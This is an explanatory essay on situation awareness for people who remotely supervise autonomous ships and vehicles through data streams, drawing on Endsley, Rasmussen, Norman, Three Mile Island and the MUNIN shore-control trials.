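# Situation awareness when people oversee autonomous systems from outside, through data streams

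## Situation awareness and the two separations: from control and from place

People now oversee aircraft, ships and cars from outside them. A drone pilot may sit on a different continent from the aircraft. A driverless taxi that meets a blocked road can send a request for help to someone in an office, and research groups, especially in China and Norway, are working on cargo ships whose watchkeepers stay ashore. A remote operator is anyone who monitors, advises or controls a vehicle, vessel or aircraft from outside it. A remote operations centre is the room where remote operators supervise vessels or vehicles.

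A person aboard can look out of the window, hear the engine and feel the deck move. A remote operator depends on a data stream, meaning the video, readings, icons, alarms and text that arrive on the screens. Everything in the stream has come through a sensor, some software and a communications link. When something fails to come through, the screens usually don't show that it is missing.

Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, use "situation awareness" to mean what a person in either position knows about what is going on. The idea goes back to military flying in the First World War. It has since spread to air traffic control, power stations, operating theatres and ships' bridges, and has attracted some determined critics.

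### Three levels, on one ship

*Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) set out the model that most later work either uses or criticizes. In this model, situation awareness means perceiving what matters in a situation (level 1), understanding what it means (level 2) and anticipating what comes next (level 3).

A small container ship is heading north through a coastal channel at night, with one officer on watch. The officer sees a red light off the starboard bow and a radar echo on the same bearing, four nautical miles away. When the officer checks again, the bearing has not changed but the range has shrunk. Noticing these things is level 1 of situation awareness.

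At Level 2, the officer interprets these observations. A steady bearing with a falling range means that the two vessels are on course to collide. The red light is the other vessel's port sidelight, so it is crossing from right to left, and under the international collision rules the ship that has the other on its starboard side must give way. At Level 3, the officer projects what will happen next. If the range is closing at 16 knots, the vessels will cover the four miles between them in 15 minutes. The officer would usually turn to starboard to pass behind the other vessel, but the chart shows a shoal a mile to the east, so the officer also has to work out how long the ship can hold the new course before turning back.

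Awareness can fail at any of these points. An officer who never looks up misses the light. Another may see it but mistake it for a lamp on the shore. A third may understand the crossing but forget the shoal, and won't realize anything is wrong until the water gets shallow.

In Endsley's account, situation awareness is limited mainly by how much people can attend to and hold in working memory. Experience eases both limits because a practised officer recognises a crossing situation as a familiar pattern instead of assembling it from parts. The levels do not run strictly in order. An officer who knows that a ferry leaves the next harbour at ten will search for its lights before they are visible, so anticipation directs perception. Endsley uses "situation awareness" for the state of knowledge and "situation assessment" for the process of reaching it. A poor data stream can harm awareness by leaving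 a person with a wrong picture, or harm assessment by making a correct picture so laborious to build that it comes too late.

### Two loops

The officer on the ship both knows things and acts. Engineers describe this activity as a control loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that steers a system. A person is in the loop when their actions are part of the cycle, as when someone watches the compass, turns the wheel and watches the compass again. An autopilot completes the same loop without human action.

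People who use the phrase "out of the loop" professionally do not agree on what it means. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2019) reports the discussions of a working group of researchers and car makers from Europe, North America and Japan, whose members found that they had fundamentally different loops in mind. Some authors mean that the driver has let go of the wheel and pedals, others that the driver has stopped watching the road, and a few mean something close to daydreaming. One of the earliest uses the group found is in a 1972 Goodyear Aerospace patent for automated aircraft control, in which "the controller could be left out of the loop" while a computer directed the planes. That controller seems to be an air traffic controller, who would already have been outside the aircraft.

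Merat and colleagues start from a standard model of driving as three nested control loops. In the innermost loop, the driver steers and brakes from moment to moment. The middle loop covers manoeuvres that take seconds to minutes, such as changing lane or crossing a junction. The outermost loop is navigation, which takes minutes to hours. They point out that this model leaves out the flow of information between the driver, the vehicle and the road.

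That flow forms its own cycle, an information loop, in which a person looks, updates their picture of the situation, and uses that picture to decide where to look next. When someone steers by hand, the two loops are hard to separate. Drivers have to look ahead at regular intervals to stay in lane, and more often at higher speed or on a crowded, winding road. A driver who stops looking soon drifts, and the drift prompts them to look again. Once automation does the steering, the task no longer requires the person to look, though they may go on looking just as carefully.

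The working group's definitions combine physical control with monitoring. A driver who steers and watches is in the loop, and one who watches while the automation steers is on the loop. A driver who is not watching is out of the loop, even with their hands on the wheel.

These definitions suit a car with a windscreen, where watching the situation is nearly the same as knowing it. They fit a remote operator less well, because someone ashore can watch a screen constantly and still not know about a fishing boat that the radar software filtered out as noise. Judged by attention, this person is on the loop, but they could not safely take over. For remote work it is safer to define "out of the loop" in terms of understanding. This is in the spirit of the researchers David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who argued in 1997 that people removed from a control loop interact less with the system and may lose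 track of its state. A person is then out of the loop when they no longer control a system and have lost the understanding needed to take it over.

The reverse mismatch, being in the control loop without the information needed to act, is common in designs that rely on an emergency button. Maritimt's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*, an article in the maritime trade press, warns that an override or a final approval step creates only an appearance of control if the operator lacks the information, understanding or opportunity to use it well. A working stop button would not help the officer in the channel respond to a light that nobody had noticed.

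### Out of control, out of place

When a ship or car becomes "autonomous", people tend to lose both control of it (through automation) and their presence on board (through remoteness). Either change can happen without the other, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

Specialists in maritime human factors have for some time distinguished separation from control from separation from place. Lützhöft and Relling (2018) note in lecture slides that the engineering body SAE gave up the word autonomy because people were using it as a synonym for automation. They still find the word helpful for discussing certain large changes to a system, and they list moving responsibility to a remote location, using artificial intelligence, and reducing or removing the people on site as separate changes. Earthy's *Evolution of Human Factors standards* likewise lists "control from a distance" and the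 replacement of a job by a machine as different relationships between people and robotic systems. Working from outside is also older than the present wave of automation. *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) surveys one approach to display design, both for people who control a vehicle from within, as drivers or pilots, and for people who control it from outside, including air traffic controllers.

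Crossing the two changes gives four kinds of job.

| | The person is aboard | The person is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **The person steers** | Pilot flying by hand | Drone pilot steering from the ground |
| **Automation steers** | Pilot watching an autopilot | Supervisor ashore of an autonomous ship |

A pilot flying by hand both controls the aircraft and sits inside it. Steering forces the pilot to look regularly, and the cockpit provides a view, engine noise, vibration and the feel of the controls without the pilot having to seek them out.

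A pilot watching an autopilot is no longer steering, and experiments from around 1980 found such pilots slower to notice a change in how the aircraft responded. But the pilot is still in the aircraft, and can hear a change in the engine's sound without deciding to check the engine, look out the window, and reach the controls.

The drone pilot, by contrast, controls the aircraft but is not aboard it. The pilot sees only what the camera shows and cannot feel the aircraft shake. But because the pilot is flying it by hand, every correction requires a fresh look at the picture, and a command that produces no response is an immediate sign that something is wrong.

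The supervisor ashore has lost both control and place. They have no steering task that makes them look at the screen every few seconds, and when they do look, they see only the data stream. Being in the cockpit partly makes up for the control a pilot gives to the autopilot, and being in control partly makes up for a drone pilot's distance from the aircraft. The supervisor has neither compensation, so we would expect the two losses to do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. This is an inference from how the jobs work, and testing it would take an experiment that varied both conditions at once, with the same task and the same people.

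The supervisor also has more to be aware of. An officer on a conventional ship knows their own intentions, but a supervisor ashore must perceive, understand and anticipate what the navigation software is about to do, as well as the movements of other vessels. Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Explainable AI for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, review 100 studies on how to make such automation transparent and count opaque decision-making among the main barriers to the safe adoption of these ships. Porathe, in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, expects that on long ocean passages one operator will oversee several vessels and will lose skill and "ship sense" because they seldom need to intervene.

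In *Human-centred maritime autonomy*, Earthy, Lützhöft and colleagues (2019) dispute the frequent claim that autonomous shipping reduces human error. They argue that any problem connected with people will move with the people from ship to shore, where different people will make different mistakes.

### What a remote operator may be asked to do

Remote operators do three rather different kinds of work, and each calls for a different sort of awareness.

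In remote control, the person steers, brakes or manoeuvres directly from a distance. They are in the innermost driving loop, where even a slightly outdated picture can matter. They need all three levels of awareness continuously.

In remote assistance, the vehicle keeps driving itself, and a distant person, the assistant, supplies advice or information. A driverless car might stop behind a lorry that is blocking its lane. The assistant looks through the cameras, judges that the lorry is unloading and will not move, and confirms that the car may steer around it. If no answer comes, the car should remain in or reach by itself a minimal risk condition, a safe state that is usually a stop. The assistant's task is difficult because they were not watching the street beforehand and must work out what is happening from whatever the cameras show at that moment.

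Supervisory control means setting goals for an automated system, monitoring it and stepping in when needed. Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer whose definition is the usual reference, described operators who program a computer intermittently and receive information from it continually, while the computer itself closes the control loop. In one version, the machine runs indefinitely, and a person checks on it from time to time and adjusts its instructions. In another, the machine carries out an instruction, reports back and waits. Because the machine makes the fast corrections on board, supervisory control tolerates a slow link much better than remote control does. But the supervisor often has to notice trouble without a prompt, whereas an assistant receives a question from the system.

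In one shift, a supervisor ashore may set a route in the morning, answer a query from a ship at noon and take the helm in the afternoon because a sensor has failed. Porathe treats this last step as the central design question in a concept paper on operators who monitor several unmanned ships, asking how an interface can get the operator into the loop quickly when something unexpected happens.

Standards bodies have described the general problem but not yet solved it. ISO, the international standards organisation, published the technical report ISO/TR 9241-810 in 2020, and its European counterpart, CEN, adopted the text unchanged as *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2022). Earlier standards in the series treat a machine as a tool that somebody uses. The report argues that robotic, intelligent and autonomous systems need a different model, closer to working with a colleague. It asks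 how you work out that something has gone wrong between you and another person on a shared task, what you make of a team member who starts behaving oddly, and what safe state you can fall back on if the cooperation fails. It then asks the reader to consider the same questions with a machine as the colleague. The report covers both autonomous vehicles and software agents, though it is less obvious what the loop would be for software agents.

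The report offers "issues not answers" and leaves solutions to future standards. It defines no terms. Earthy, who chaired the responsible ISO subcommittee, suggests in his slides on the report that performance standards, possibly mandatory ones, might have to set how much delay is acceptable and who has the authority to override.

### Measuring awareness

Nobody can observe awareness directly, and the methods for measuring it give conflicting results. *Design for AI enhanced operator* sorts these methods into five types: performance measures, questions asked while the task is running, questions asked while it is frozen, self-ratings afterwards, and ratings by an observer.

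The best-known frozen method is SAGAT, the situation awareness global assessment technique, which Endsley developed. The experimenter stops a simulation at an unannounced moment, blanks the screens and asks questions. For the ship in the channel, the questions might be where the nearest vessel is, whether it is on a collision course, and how close it will pass if neither vessel turns, with one question for each level of situation awareness. The experimenter then scores the answers against the simulator's record, so the score does not depend on how the run turns out. But the method requires a simulator, interrupts the work and favors operators who memorize information. A good operator who doesn't memorize a number because it is always on the screen gets no credit for knowing where to look. The method also tests awareness only of what somebody thought to ask about.

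When experimenters ask questions during the task, they leave the displays on and time the answers. This way, people get credit for knowing where to look, but answering is extra work when they may already be busy.

SART, the situation awareness rating technique, is cheaper. After the task, people rate ten aspects of it from 1 to 7. The ratings form three groups: demands on attention (D), the supply of attention they had available (S), and their understanding of the situation (U). The score is

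SA = U − (D − S)

so awareness goes up with understanding and down when demand outruns supply. What this misses is anything that people do not know they have missed, and for remote operators that is a serious fault. Take some invented figures. An operator watches ten vessels in a busy strait and reports understanding of 15, demand of 18 and supply of 22, which gives 19. Now suppose that the software drops nine of the vessels from the display. The strait looks calm, the same operator reports understanding of 18, demand of 6 and supply of 20, and the score rises to 32. The picture has got much worse and the rating has improved.

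Performance measures record what people do, such as how soon they notice a fault or how close their ship comes to another vessel. These outcomes ultimately matter most, but they are an uncertain guide to awareness. An officer who understands the situation perfectly can still turn the wrong way, and a ship can avoid a collision through luck or its autopilot even when the officer has noticed nothing. Observers' ratings have a related weakness, because observers can see where an operator looks and what the operator does but must guess what the operator has understood.

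When operators are remote, any method that scores their answers against a key has to specify whether the key is the actual situation or what the display showed. An operator who reports the display exactly may get full marks against the display but score badly against the actual situation. Experimenters using a simulator have both records and can usefully score answers against each, because comparing the two scores separates information lost in the data stream from information lost by the operator.

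*A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* (2025) draws on interviews with 16 people who work regularly with robots, and concludes that what a person needs to know changes with the conditions, the task and each team member's role. It therefore defines shortfalls as gaps between the awareness a moment requires and the awareness a person has. For example, a supervisor of six ships in open water does not need the bearing of every vessel around each ship, but does need those bearings for a ship that enters a harbour. A list of questions written for the open sea will not test whether the supervisor has them.

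### The dispute over the concept

The oldest complaint about situation awareness is that the concept explains nothing. In 1995, the psychologist John Flach warned of circular reasoning, in which we infer that people lost situation awareness because they responded wrongly, then say they responded wrongly because they lost it.

Sidney Dekker and Roel van Winsen, safety researchers at Griffith University in Australia, make this point most forcefully. In their view, the 1995 model treats awareness as a mental copy of the world that is either accurate or inaccurate. They think this can mislead investigators after an accident, because investigators who know the outcome also know which details mattered and can always find one that the operator did not act on. When they call this "loss of situation awareness", they give a technical name to an error they identified in hindsight. Dekker and van Winsen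 are also unimpressed by the amount of supporting research, because a popular model creates demand for data and sets the criteria by which the data count as evidence.

Their strongest argument is about the consequences of the term "situation awareness", which has spread from design manuals to accident reports and then to court. They cite Karl Lilgert, an officer of a Canadian ferry that struck an island and sank in 2006. A court convicted him in 2013, and they write that he went to jail because prosecutors could argue that he had neglected a duty to maintain situation awareness. They concede that he might have gone to prison anyway.

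Ocean Autonomy's Norwegian article *When technology takes the night watch* gives an example of the habit they object to. It cites earlier studies that rank lost awareness among the chief reasons for the human errors behind accidents at sea, an explanation close to Flach's circle. The article also lists screens that cause glare, instruments several metres from the steering position and controls that need several steps for a simple task. An investigator can check any of these without knowing whether an accident followed.

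In 2015 Endsley replied to her critics that her model is not static, because it contains a feedback loop, and not strictly "in the head", because it includes the environment and the person's actions on it. Measurement provides a better answer to the charge of circularity. If an experimenter scores awareness before anything has gone wrong, the concept can be tested by checking whether the score predicts later performance. How well the scores predict performance is less settled than it seemed. One large meta-analysis reported a strong link, but it included only positive, statistically significant correlations, and critics pointed out that this selection guarantees a positive result and inflates its size.

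Neville Stanton and Paul Salmon, who work in ergonomics, argue that awareness belongs to the entire system of people and machines. In *Human Performance in the Spotlight*, Salmon explains that no single person or device holds all the awareness that a complex system needs. People with the same information still see a situation differently because their tasks and experience differ, so he thinks a system needs compatible views rather than identical ones, and reliable exchanges of information between those who hold them. He describes a collision in which an automated vehicle had detected an obstacle but did not inform the person operating it. In his experience, such failures are mostly failures to exchange information, and he concludes that "systems lose SA and not the individuals working within them".

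Endsley rejects the idea that awareness can be anywhere in the system. She replied that displays and computers are sources of awareness, but that "inanimate objects do not have 'awareness' of the situation or of anything else". She worries that designers who accept the idea may be satisfied once the information is somewhere in the system.

That worry is justified for remote oversight. A radar echo stored in a ship's computer doesn't help a supervisor whose display omits it, and saying that the system was aware of the echo would obscure what went wrong. But Salmon is right about where to look for the cause. If the echo never reached the display, it makes no sense to ask why the supervisor lost awareness of it, because the supervisor never had that awareness. It seems best to keep the word awareness for people, as Endsley does, and to look for explanations along the whole chain from sensor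 to screen. To meet the hindsight objection, investigators should establish what was on the operator's screen at each moment before asking what the operator ought to have understood.

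## How a physical scene becomes symbols on a screen

Suppose a five-metre wooden fishing boat with two people aboard is drifting side-on, its engine off, one nautical mile ahead of an autonomous ship. A lookout on the ship's bridge would see the boat itself, but a supervisor ashore sees only a representation of it produced by a series of devices and programs. Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, describe the same process for driverless road vehicles. Technology takes the scene apart, transmits it and reconstructs it for the operator, and distortion can enter at any step.

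### From the water to the screen

The boat first has to register on a sensor. Abramowicz-Gerigk and Burciu, in *Situational Awareness in Autonomous Shipping Ship Domain in Remote MASS Operation*, list the equipment such a ship may carry, which includes radar, laser rangefinders, ordinary and infrared cameras, microphones, and a receiver for AIS, the radio system on which ships broadcast their identity and position. The cameras and radar turn light, heat and radio echoes into pixels and echo strengths. Wood reflects radar weakly, so a low wooden hull can return a fainter echo than the waves around it. Many small boats carry no AIS transmitter. A camera does better in daylight, but if it spreads a 60-degree view over 1,920 pixels, the boat is about five pixels wide. The radar reading can also be a few seconds old, because the antenna typically takes two or three seconds to turn and can detect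 the boat only once per turn.

Software on board then turns the readings into objects. For the boat it should produce a track, meaning a position, course and speed that it updates over time, along with a label such as "small craft" and perhaps a confidence score. The software needs a threshold below which it discards readings as noise. If engineers set it too low, steep waves can appear on the supervisor's screen as boats, and if they set it too high, the real boat can disappear. Even a boat that is detected may get the wrong label. Five pixels of hull could be labelled a buoy, which matters because a buoy doesn't travel or carry people. When an echo fades, many trackers extend the track from its last known course, so the screen can show a boat that no sensor has picked up for several seconds.

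The sensors may also disagree. In the arrangement Abramowicz-Gerigk and Burciu describe, algorithms combine the sensor data into one picture, and the operator works from the output of the ship's integrated automation system. If the camera picks up the boat and the radar does not, the combined picture will either show the boat or leave it out, and the operator may never learn that the sensors disagreed.

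The next step is choosing what to send, because the sensors produce far more data than most links at sea can carry. The selection might include the forward camera's images and the tracks that the software expects to pass within half a mile. Whether it includes the boat depends on the software's estimate of the boat's drift, so an error in the track can exclude the boat at this step. Confidence scores are easy to leave out because they look like clutter, but without them a weak guess looks the same as a firm identification when it arrives.

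Compression shrinks the remaining data. If the ship reduces the video to 640 pixels across, the boat is less than two pixels wide. Video compression also discards faint, fine detail and reuses parts of the previous image that have hardly changed. This works well for a face on a video call, but a grey hull on a grey sea is faint, fine detail that hardly changes, so the resulting picture may show smooth water. A track is only a few numbers and can pass through intact, so the supervisor may have an icon for a boat that is invisible in the video, and may reasonably wonder which to believe.

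The link should deliver data unchanged but late, and it can lose some. If a video player stops receiving data, it may leave the last image on the screen, which looks much like a live view of a calm sea. Even a correct position shows where the boat was earlier. At 12 knots, the ship moves about six metres closer with every second of delay.

The display software turns numbers into a symbol, such as a green triangle with a label. It probably has no icon for two people standing up and waving. The triangle has sharp edges even when the evidence for it is vague, and on a chart zoomed out to show the whole route, the triangle for a ferry may cover it.

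Finally, the supervisor looks at the triangle and concludes that something small is a mile ahead and will pass clear. They may overlook the triangle, misread its label, or mistake a motionless icon for a buoy. They also can't tell from the triangle which of the earlier steps went well.

### Signals, signs and symbols

An icon, number or label on a display is a symbol because it stands for a state of the world and somebody has to interpret it. In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge; Signals, Signs, and Symbols* (1983), Jens Rasmussen used the word more narrowly, for one of three ways people use information.

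Rasmussen's example is a flowmeter, a dial that shows how fast liquid is moving through a pipe. An operator who adjusts the flow to hold the needle on a mark is using the needle as a signal, continuously correcting the gap between the two without interpreting it further. The needle is a sign when it prompts the operator to apply a learned rule, such as recalibrating the meter if the needle is in the wrong place with the valve shut. If the needle is still in the wrong place after that, the rule no longer helps. The operator now has to think about what the pipe, the valve and the meter do, and may suspect a leak. The reading becomes a symbol in Rasmussen's sense only at this point, when the operator uses it to reason.

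Rasmussen pairs these uses with three kinds of behaviour, which are skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based. Skilled action runs without conscious attention, and people often cannot say what information they used. Signs trigger stored routines but do not help people predict how a system will respond to an unfamiliar disturbance. Symbols do help with this, but people can attend to only a few elements of a problem at once, so they have to work through interacting causes in a series of small steps. Rasmussen notes that they seldom pause to go back and try another line of reasoning.

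A helmsman who steers around the wooden boat by eye uses the sight of it as a signal, turning until the gap between bow and boat opens at the right rate. When a triangle turns red at half a mile, the supervisor treats it as a sign and follows the procedure for red triangles. If the speed beside the triangle changes from 0 knots to 9 and back to 0, the supervisor has to reason about the cause. The boat's engine may have started and stalled, or the tracker may have confused the boat with a wave.

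For Rasmussen, the difference depends on the person's intentions and expectations rather than the form of the display, so a screen does not by itself force anyone to reason. A drone pilot who steers by live video is using signals. But a track that jumps every few seconds is too intermittent for practised, continuous control, which pushes the supervisor towards rules or reasoning for a task that a helmsman does by eye. Vicente and Rasmussen's *Ecological Interface Design* later made it a basic design goal that an interface should not force people to think at a higher level than the task demands.

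### From handling pulp to reading numbers

Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) examines this change at several companies that were introducing computers, including three paper mills. Mill operators who had judged pulp by its feel and smell now sat in a control room and read figures about it. According to Zuboff, physical cues need no inference, but people have to work out how the figures relate to one another and to the world outside.

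Many workers found this distressing. Burton-Jones's *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?* quotes the book's description of workers who felt that they could no longer see or touch their work. One operator thought the computer made the job both easier and more complicated, and asked, "What does that number actually mean?" According to The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book, *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, some workers depended on a machine they did not trust, while others learned to rely on it completely. People who cannot check a number can only choose whether to believe it, which helps explain both reactions.

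Zuboff did not think the loss was permanent. She thought distance from the process gave people room to reflect, and she expected those who mastered the new reasoning to eventually do it without spelling out each step. The trouble may therefore have been worst just after the changeover. But the mill workers had handled pulp for years and knew what the numbers referred to. A supervisor ashore who has never kept a watch at sea would lack that kind of experience to help interpret the data. Zuboff's evidence comes from what people said and did in a handful of workplaces, so it illustrates the difficulty vividly but doesn't show how many errors the difficulty causes.

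The workers also had trouble telling whether their own actions had taken effect. Zuboff expresses their doubt this way: "Have I done anything? How can I be sure?" They operated the machinery through a computer, and using the computer did not feel like doing something to the pulp.

### The valve light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of the second reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened, as it should. The valve stuck open when the pressure fell again, and cooling water kept escaping. The operators believed the valve had closed because of a light in the control room. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reported in October 1979 that the light showed only that a signal to close had been sent. The plant had installed the light after a relief valve stuck open in an incident a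 year earlier. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, lists the lack of a true position indicator among the root causes and calls a "command to close" signal an inadequate proxy for one.

The false belief affected how the operators read their other instruments. The system was losing water, but the level in the pressurizer, the tank below the valve, was rising. Steam had mixed into the coolant, so that level no longer showed how much water was left. Training had taught the operators to hold it steady, and they feared that the system was filling up completely. An emergency system had automatically started pumping in 1,000 gallons a minute, and the operators cut this to less than 100. Much of the reactor core was out of the water for long periods and was severely damaged. The Commission concluded that even with the valve stuck open, the core would not have been damaged if the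 operators had left the pumps running at full flow.

Other available evidence contradicted the light. BTW Media lists a hotter-than-normal drain pipe, a filling sump, rising radiation in the containment building and falling coolant pressure. But no display put these facts together, and more than a hundred alarms were also competing for the operators' attention. Some of the key indicators were on the back of the control panel, several instruments went off their scales, and the alarm printer fell far behind events and jammed at one point. Operators stopped the leak after about two hours and 22 minutes by closing a second valve.

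Rasmussen quotes the operators' testimony to Congress to show how hard it is to move from signs to symbols. One operator, Frederick, said he had interpreted a gauge according to the emergency procedures, which covered only the accidents the designers had foreseen. He added that hardly any of the plant's readings showed directly what was going on: "They are all implied measurements." His colleague Faust described how the crew searched for the right procedure, although nobody had written one.

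The light was one of several causes of the accident. The Commission also faulted the training, the procedures, the design of the control room, and a manufacturer and regulator that had disregarded warnings. In September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, and operators there had also interfered with the emergency pumps. The consequences were slight because that reactor was running at only 9 per cent power and the leak lasted about 20 minutes. No utility received instructions on the correct response before the accident at Three Mile Island.

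Remote operation creates many more opportunities for this mistake, because software can acknowledge every command from shore. If the supervisor orders the ship to turn away from the wooden boat, the message "course change accepted" shows that the order arrived. A rudder sensor reading shows that the rudder moved, but only a changing heading shows that the ship is turning.

### Automation or missing feedback?

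In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) argues that automation does harm when it gives people too little feedback. People often blame automation itself for accidents in which the operators did not know what their equipment was doing, which he thinks is a mistake. In his view, physical isolation would be acceptable if the crew stayed up to date on the critical states of what they control.

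Norman describes a China Airlines 747 whose outer right engine slowly lost power in 1985. The autopilot corrected for the pull to the right until it could correct no further, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. He then imagines that the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot. In both cases, the captain has handed over the flying. But the first officer would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more, and the crew would have started looking for the reason.

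Norman uses the 1979 crash of a commuter aircraft landing on Cape Cod to show that the problem can occur without automation. The captain had become incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The first officer called out that the approach was too low and got no answer, but this captain hardly ever answered, so the first officer did not take his silence as a warning.

The crash shows that missing feedback can cause an accident without any automation, but a few aviation incidents cannot show that automation is safe once the feedback is good. Norman also concedes that nobody yet knew how to present feedback properly, though he was confident that adding more and more alarms was the wrong way. In two of his cases, the autopilot turned the control wheel as it compensated, so the information was there in the cockpit but easy to miss. For the wooden boat, useful feedback might be a note beside the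 triangle that the tracker has lost and regained the boat four times in the past minute.

### When the operator inherits the machine's mistake

Another of Norman's cases ended better. A flight engineer noticed that the level in one fuel tank was dropping when the engines should have been drawing from a different tank. The captain sent him into the cabin to look out of the window, and he saw fuel streaming from the wing. The gauge reading had only given the crew a reason to check, and because he could look at the wing directly, the check did not depend on the gauge being accurate.

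A supervisor ashore cannot see the water around the ship directly. Suppose the ship's classifier discards a wooden boat as wave noise. The navigation software does not steer around the boat because the boat is not in its data. The supervisor's display draws on the same data, so the supervisor sees open water and lets the ship continue. Nobody should count the supervisor as an independent check on the classifier, because the display shows only the classifier's conclusions.

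A supervisor cannot solve this by being cautious. Abramowicz-Gerigk and Burciu expect remote operators to keep a larger clear area around a ship than a captain aboard would, because people with an uncertain picture give extra weight to possible losses. They infer this from a psychological theory of risky choice and have not measured it in operators. Even if they are right, a wider margin helps only when the supervisor knows a boat is there but not exactly where.

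The danger is smaller when the software detects its own uncertainty. In one scenario from Schrank and colleagues, a driverless vehicle stops at a puddle that reflects the surrounding buildings. The software cannot determine whether the way is clear, so the vehicle requests help from a remote operator, who can recognise the water in the camera image. But if the software had classified a deep hole as a puddle with high confidence, the vehicle would have driven on without requesting help.

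How well an operator can catch that kind of error depends on how much the data have been processed. Raw video preserves the most detail and lets the supervisor judge the scene directly, so they may see a hull where the classifier found only waves. But both rely on the same camera, and fog, glare or a dirty lens obscures the view for both. Somebody also has to watch the video, which a supervisor of six ships can seldom do.

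The supervisor can check processed tracks for consistency, for example by noticing that a "buoy" is moving or that the chart shows no buoy there. But if a track behaves plausibly, the supervisor has no reason to doubt its label, and the supervisor can't inspect a track that the software never created. Showing the radar and camera tracks separately would allow more checking, because the supervisor could see that one sensor had picked up the boat and the other had not.

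Text usually preserves the least of the scene. "Path ahead clear" gives the classifier's conclusion without any of the evidence, and the supervisor can compare it only with other messages, which probably come from the same data. But the source of a message matters most. A radio call from the people in the wooden boat is an independent check because it doesn't depend on the ship's sensors or its classifier. A warning from a coastal traffic station that has picked up the boat on its own radar is also an independent check.

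## Sensory cues that people on board have and remote operators lack

A crew aboard the autonomous ship could check some of what the display showed against their own senses, while a supervisor ashore has only the display. If the display showed the engine running normally but the deck had stopped vibrating, someone on board would go below and look.

### What people aboard notice without looking

An officer on board can feel from the ship's roll how the waves are meeting the hull. Slamming, the jolt when the bow drops onto a wave, suggests that the ship is going too fast for the weather. A car driver feels acceleration, bends and hills through pressure from the seat. Linkov and Vanžura (2021) argue in *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* that tests for remote drivers should specifically cover what drivers in the car learn from touch and motion, such as the slope and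 the vehicle's speed.

People on board can feel and hear what is happening to the machine. A driver can feel gravel through the steering wheel, and an experienced engineer may hear a worn bearing before any gauge reading changes. Remote operators lack these cues, and the pilot of a drone that crashed near Nogales, Arizona, in 2006 had shut off its engine from the ground without realising it. Smell can also warn of problems that no sensor was fitted to detect, such as hot brakes or burning insulation behind a panel.

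Peripheral vision is poor at detail but good at detecting movement, so a driver notices a cyclist drawing alongside and can glance over in less than a second, whereas a remote operator may have to turn a camera. Mutzenich's doctoral thesis, *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (2022), cites early field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles in which operators first responded to a problem by looking around with the cameras, even though the automatic panning took 18 seconds.

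These cues also overlap, which makes errors easier to catch. If a speedometer sticks at 30 as the car speeds up, the driver still hears the wind get louder and sees the hedges go by faster.

### Ship sense

Mariners combine many of these cues when they handle a vessel, a skill that J. Prison and colleagues call "ship sense". Man, Lundh and colleagues (2015) explain in *From desk to field* that ship handlers use this skill to maintain what Prison calls harmony, a balance between the vessel and its surroundings that takes constant work. Harmony depends on the situation outside, on the ship's inertia and instruments, and on the handler's spatial awareness, theoretical knowledge and experience.

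Ship handlers need more than a general knowledge of inertia to time a turn. A heavily loaded ship goes on turning after the helmsman centres the rudder, so the handler has to order opposite rudder before the bow reaches the new heading. The right moment depends on the load, the wind and the depth of water that day. A handler who can feel the swing build up and see the bow move against the shore can time the order by the ship's actual response. Handlers may rely mostly on instruments in mid-ocean, but the view and the feel of the ship matter more at a narrow harbour entrance.

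A captain who moves ashore keeps their knowledge and experience, but much of that experience consists of knowing what certain sensations mean, and those sensations are no longer there. Lynch (2025), in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, expects their absence to make decisions harder and operators more dependent on their equipment. *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain* (Saghafian, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 32 people taking over simulated ships remotely, in which it made little difference whether they were navigators or video gamers. Perhaps the navigators' experience was of little use without the usual sensations, or perhaps the tasks were ones that a gamer could do.

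### The MUNIN shore-control trials

The European Union project MUNIN (Maritime Unmanned Navigation through Intelligence in Networks) studied whether unmanned cargo ships could cross oceans under supervision from shore. Man, Porathe and two colleagues tested a prototype of its control centre over two days with four master mariners, who are qualified to captain ships, and one ship engineer. The participants had 3 to 18 years of experience at sea and received about two hours of preparation, half of it individual instruction and practice.

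Each operator monitored six simulated ships. Every ship had a dashboard with nine panels. Each panel had a flag that was green when all was well, yellow when something needed attention and red when something needed immediate action. The operator also had an electronic chart, a weather chart and a display for checking and changing the ship's course and speed. An operator who needed help asked a supervisor, who could call in a captain or an engineer. A project member played the supervisor.

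In two of the five scenarios, an engine-room fault raised a yellow flag. In the third, heavy weather turned a flag from yellow to red and the software failed to find a better route. In the fourth, another ship did not follow the collision rules. In the last, the participants had to bring a ship through a channel to its anchorage and hand it over to a crew boarding there. The researchers filmed the sessions, asked the participants to think aloud and interviewed them after each scenario.

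One operator missed an alarm while busy with several tasks, and a participant said they would probably miss any alarm that made no sound. Others had trouble confirming what the display showed. One wanted cameras and microphones on the ship because "here we don't feel the wave, the sound of the engines". Another said things happened very fast and they "didn't have the sense of the urgency".

People on a ship feel the weather getting worse long before it becomes dangerous. On the dashboard, the flag stays green until a reading crosses a threshold, so an operator can go from no concern to an emergency in one step. Some operators did sense that a yellow flag would turn red, but they also complained that alarms left them too little time to react. Man and colleagues conclude that alarm thresholds suited to a ship's bridge may be wrong for a control centre. An officer aboard has usually been following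 the situation when an alarm sounds, while an operator ashore may be learning of it for the first time.

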